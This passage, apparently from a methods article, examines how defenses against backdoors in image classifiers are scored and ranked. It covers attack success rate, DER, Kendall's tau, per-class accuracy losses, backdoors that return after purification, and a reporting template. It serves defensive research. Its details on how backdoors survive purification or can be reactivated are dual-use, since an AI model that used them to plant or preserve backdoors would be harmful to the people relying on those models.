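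A count can also require the same run to meet limits on several scores. With an ASR limit of 10% and a clean-accuracy loss of at most five points, ANP passes in 14 conditions, NGF in 9, FT+SAM in 8 and i-BAU in 7. If the loss can be at most three points, ANP and FT+SAM both pass in 8, i-BAU in 5 and NGF in 3. So ANP's large lead depends on accepting a moderate loss of accuracy.

### Comparing rankings

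Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every pair of defenses and calculates

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ is the number of pairs that swap. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and a value of 0 means that half of the pairs swap.

Abad and colleagues report both ASR and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 at every poisoning rate for 11 defenses. When the rate rises from 0.5% to 20%, 15 of the 55 pairs of defenses swap order, so tau is 0.45. This suggests a lot of reordering, though five of the swaps involve META-SIFT, whose clean accuracy never exceeds 13%.

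Seven of the 11 defenses keep a clean accuracy of at least 45% at both rates. Only 3 of the 21 pairs among these seven change order between the rates, and tau is 0.71. Much of the reordering in the full list therefore comes from defenses whose clean accuracy is too low for practical use. Raising the cutoff to 50% leaves five defenses and increases tau to 0.80, so researchers should choose the cutoff before they see the rankings.

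Tau does not reflect the size of the gaps between defenses. One of the three swaps is between spectral signatures and incompatibility clustering, which are at 95.3% and 95.1% at the 20% rate. Both leave the backdoor practically intact, so their order doesn't matter. The two rankings also average over slightly different attacks, because the 20% column does not include Narcissus.

Average rank is a simpler summary, but it ignores the size of the differences between defenses. Over the 19 CIFAR-10 conditions, ANP has the best average rank of the four defenses (1.37), followed by NGF (2.58), i-BAU (2.84) and FT+SAM (3.21). ANP ranks fourth against LC, where it fails completely, but FT+SAM also ranks fourth against WaNet at a 1% poisoning rate, where its 1.10% is only trivially worse than the other defenses' results.

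The order of two defenses by average rank can also depend on whether a third defense is included. In the CIFAR-100 averages, CBD and NAD are each ahead at two of the four poisoning rates, so their average ranks are tied when only those two are compared.

| Defenses compared | CBD's average rank | NAD's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| CBD and NAD | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| CBD, NAD and PDB | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| CBD, NAD, and Trap and Replace | 2.25 | 2.50 |

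Adding PDB to the comparison puts NAD ahead of CBD, while adding Trap and Replace puts CBD ahead, even though the results for CBD and NAD stay the same. Authors can therefore change the order of the defenses, even by accident, through their choice of baselines.

Defenses can be compared two at a time by counting the conditions in which each has the lower attack success rate (ASR). ANP has a lower ASR than NGF in 16 of the 19 conditions. If a gap of less than five percentage points counts as a tie, ANP wins eight, loses one and ties ten. Counting ties seems fairer, since most of them are in conditions where both defenses work well.

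### What an average DER rewards

The highest possible DER depends on the undefended ASR, so even a perfect defense would score only 0.58 against WaNet at a 0.5% poisoning rate. A useless defense can get the same score against a strong attack. Suppose an attack always works on a CIFAR-10 model with 94% clean accuracy, and the defense makes the model assign every image to the same class, one other than the attacker's target. ASR falls to 0 and accuracy to 10%, so the DER is (1 − 0.84 + 1)/2 = 0.58.

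How much this distorts an average depends on the comparison. If $A_0$ is the undefended ASR, $A_1$ the ASR after defense and $L$ the loss of clean accuracy, and if the defense raises neither ASR nor accuracy, then

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1+A_0}{2} - \frac{A_1+L}{2}.$$

The first term is the same for every defense tested on the same attacked model, so it cancels when two defenses face exactly the same conditions. Average DER then ranks them by mean ASR plus mean loss of accuracy. On the 19 CIFAR-10 conditions, average DER is 0.88 for ANP, 0.85 for NGF, and 0.82 for both i-BAU and FT+SAM, out of a possible 0.94.

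The ceiling makes average DER misleading when the conditions differ. In Min and colleagues' tests, a perfect defense would average a DER of 0.99 over six attacks at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 0.88 over the same attacks at 0.5%. A plot of average DER against poisoning rate could make the defense look worse at low rates, when only the attacks got weaker. Missing runs have a similar effect. If one defense crashes in several conditions with weak attacks, its average covers mostly strong attacks and has a higher ceiling than the other defenses' averages.

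Leaving out conditions with a low undefended ASR reduces the problem, provided the authors state the cutoff and apply it to every defense. Another option is to divide the fall in ASR by the undefended ASR, but this ratio is very noisy when the undefended ASR is small. It seems simplest to report the undefended ASR, the ASR after defense and the loss of accuracy separately.

### Weights based on a threat model

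DER counts one point of clean accuracy as equal to one point of ASR. Whether this is right depends on how often the model will meet a trigger and how much harm a successful attack does. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that carry the trigger and $c$ the harm of a successful attack, measured in ordinary mistakes. A rough expected cost of using a defense is

$$q\,c\cdot\text{ASR} + (1-q)\,L .$$

(This ignores triggered inputs that the model assigns to some other wrong class.)

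On the CIFAR-10 conditions, ANP's mean ASR is 14.2 points lower than FT+SAM's, but ANP loses 1.4 points more clean accuracy. If a successful attack does as much harm as any other mistake, ANP is the better choice only when more than about 9% of inputs carry a trigger. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A defender rarely knows the share of triggered inputs, $q$, or the relative harm of an attack, $c$, but may well be able to say whether $q$ is above or below the threshold.

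The same reasoning applies to poisoning rates. The next table shows the average ASR after defense over the six attacks that Min and colleagues tested at all three rates.

| Defense | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 2.4% | 1.8% | 20.2% |
| NGF | 13.0% | 14.3% | 15.4% |
| i-BAU | 30.1% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| FT+SAM | 11.5% | 14.5% | 36.9% |

Between poisoning rates of 5% and 0.5%, three of the six pairs of defenses swap order, so Kendall's tau is 0. NGF is the best of the four defenses at 0.5%. A defender who expects an attack at one of these two rates should prefer NGF to ANP if they think the 0.5% attack is more than about 69% likely.

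This result also depends on LC. For a defender who is sure that the rate is 0.5% and considers the other five attacks equally likely, NGF is better than ANP only if LC has a probability above about 7%. A defender whose data comes from a source that cannot change labels might give LC a higher probability, because it is one of the two clean-label attacks in the list, while one who lets strangers label the data might give it a lower probability, since dirty-label attacks are easier to carry out.

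Weights like these are guesses, and researchers could choose them to favor their own method. Stating them lets readers see such a choice. A plain average is also weighted, by how many conditions of each kind the researchers happened to run.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

All the summaries so far treat clean accuracy as one number. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, looked at what purification does to each class. They compared a model's accuracy on every class before and after purification and counted only the losses:

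$$D_c = \max\left(0,\ A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\right).$$

From these they calculate the largest loss in any class and a tail loss, which is the average over the worst-hit 20% of classes.

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in one class because it averages over all classes. On a balanced dataset with 100 classes, a 52-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points, and gains in other classes can offset that.

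Song and colleagues tested six purification methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, with a tuning set of 5% of the training data and three repetitions. For each method, they considered several versions of the purified model, such as different pruning settings, and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. Every model they examined would therefore count as a success by the usual standards. The table shows their results for BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. The D3 method moves the model's weights away from their backdoored starting point.

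| Defense | ASR | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Tail loss (points) | Worst-class loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| Fine-pruning | 3.74% | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 |
| ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| i-BAU | 0.77% | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 |
| D3 | 2.06% | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 |
| NAD | 0.94% | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 |

ANP preserves overall accuracy better than i-BAU, D3 or NAD, but it has by far the largest worst-class loss, which occurs in the attacker's target class. The attack, dataset and network are the same in both comparisons, so the ranking changes only because the measure does. Tail loss ranks the defenses in nearly the same order as overall accuracy, so ANP's damage is concentrated in very few classes.

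Overall accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls sharply. Against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-100, D3 reduced the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but one class lost 24 to 26 points in each repetition.

In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and defense, the target class was never the class with the largest loss. Different defenses also tend to damage different classes. The median overlap between the worst-hit classes of two defenses was 0.22, where 1 means the classes are the same. A defender who cares about a particular class would have to check that class after purification.

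However, some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose purification does no systematic harm but, in a typical class, changes about ten answers from right to wrong and about ten from wrong to right. The change in a class's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Among 100 classes, the largest loss would typically be about 11 points and the tail loss about 6. The figures for plain fine-tuning and fine-pruning are not much higher.

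Ten changes each way is a guess, but it shows why these measures need a baseline, such as their values for two normally trained models that differ only in their random starting weights. Song and colleagues take the largest loss within each repetition, so averaging over three repetitions doesn't remove the bias, though chance cannot explain ANP's 52 points.

The selection rule also makes defenses harder to rank, because a repetition drops out of the average if no version of the model gets below the 10% limit. NAD's figure for WaNet on CIFAR-100 comes from one repetition out of three, and plain fine-tuning and NAD have no results for the input-aware attack with the main networks. A table of class losses should state how many repetitions qualified, because otherwise a defense that usually fails could appear to cause only small losses.

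### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR right after purification may not last, according to two 2024 papers that Song and colleagues cite. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* found that models with a low ASR after purification can still quickly regain the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-activation Attack* found that backdoors can lie dormant after purification until an attacker reactivates them.

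This matters most to people who will train the purified model further or let others do so. It could also change a ranking, because a defense that leaves an ASR of 5% and keeps it there may be preferable to one that reaches 0% but lets the backdoor return.

To compare how much of a backdoor survives each defense, researchers could give every purified model the same small amount of further training on data with a few poisoned samples, then measure the ASR again. They would need to do the same to a model that never had a backdoor, because it might also learn the trigger from those samples. The difference between the two ASRs would show how much of the old backdoor survived. A model that someone will deploy without further training needs a different test, in which the attacker can change only the trigger.

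### A reporting template

Abad and colleagues recommend that papers report averages and standard deviations over repeated runs, running time, and how a defense affects a model without a backdoor. Only about 5% of the papers they surveyed report running time, yet in their own tests incompatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB sometimes failed to finish within ten hours. The effect on a clean model can also be large, as it was for i-BAU on CIFAR-100.

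The template below combines these recommendations with the summaries above.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker controls; whether they know the defense; any weights given to attacks and rates |
| Defender's resources | Number of clean samples and whether the model trained on them; access to the training data; running time |
| Conditions | Attack, dataset and network; poisoning rate and number of poisoned samples |
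| Settings | Default or tuned; whether the choice used information that a real defender lacks |
| Runs | Number per condition, with a new backdoor each time; number that crashed or did not qualify |
| Attack strength | Undefended ASR for every condition |
| Main results | ASR, clean accuracy and recovery accuracy for every condition, with standard deviations |
| Summary by rate | Mean ASR at each poisoning rate, over the same attacks |
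| Summary overall | Median, mean of the worst fifth, and the worst condition by name |
| Success count | Share of conditions within stated limits for both ASR and loss of accuracy |
| Comparison with rivals | Wins, losses and ties against each rival, with the margin for a tie |
| Side effects | Accuracy on a model without a backdoor; tail loss and worst-class loss, with a baseline |
| Durability | ASR after a fixed amount of further training, next to that of a model that never had a backdoor |

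For ANP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, mean ASR is 2.4% at a 5% poisoning rate (2,500 images), 1.8% at 1% (500 images) and 20.2% at 0.5% (250 images). Across all 19 conditions, the median ASR is 1.4%, the mean of the four worst is 30.9%, and the worst is 98.2%, against LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate. ANP passes in 14 of the 19 conditions when the limits are 10% ASR and a five-point loss of accuracy. Compared with NGF using a five-point margin, it wins in eight conditions, loses in one and ties in ten.

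The entry for runs would be one per condition, and the entry for settings would be that Min and colleagues chose ANP's pruning threshold knowing the ASR. They measured only ASR and clean accuracy, so the entries for recovery, class losses and durability would be blank.
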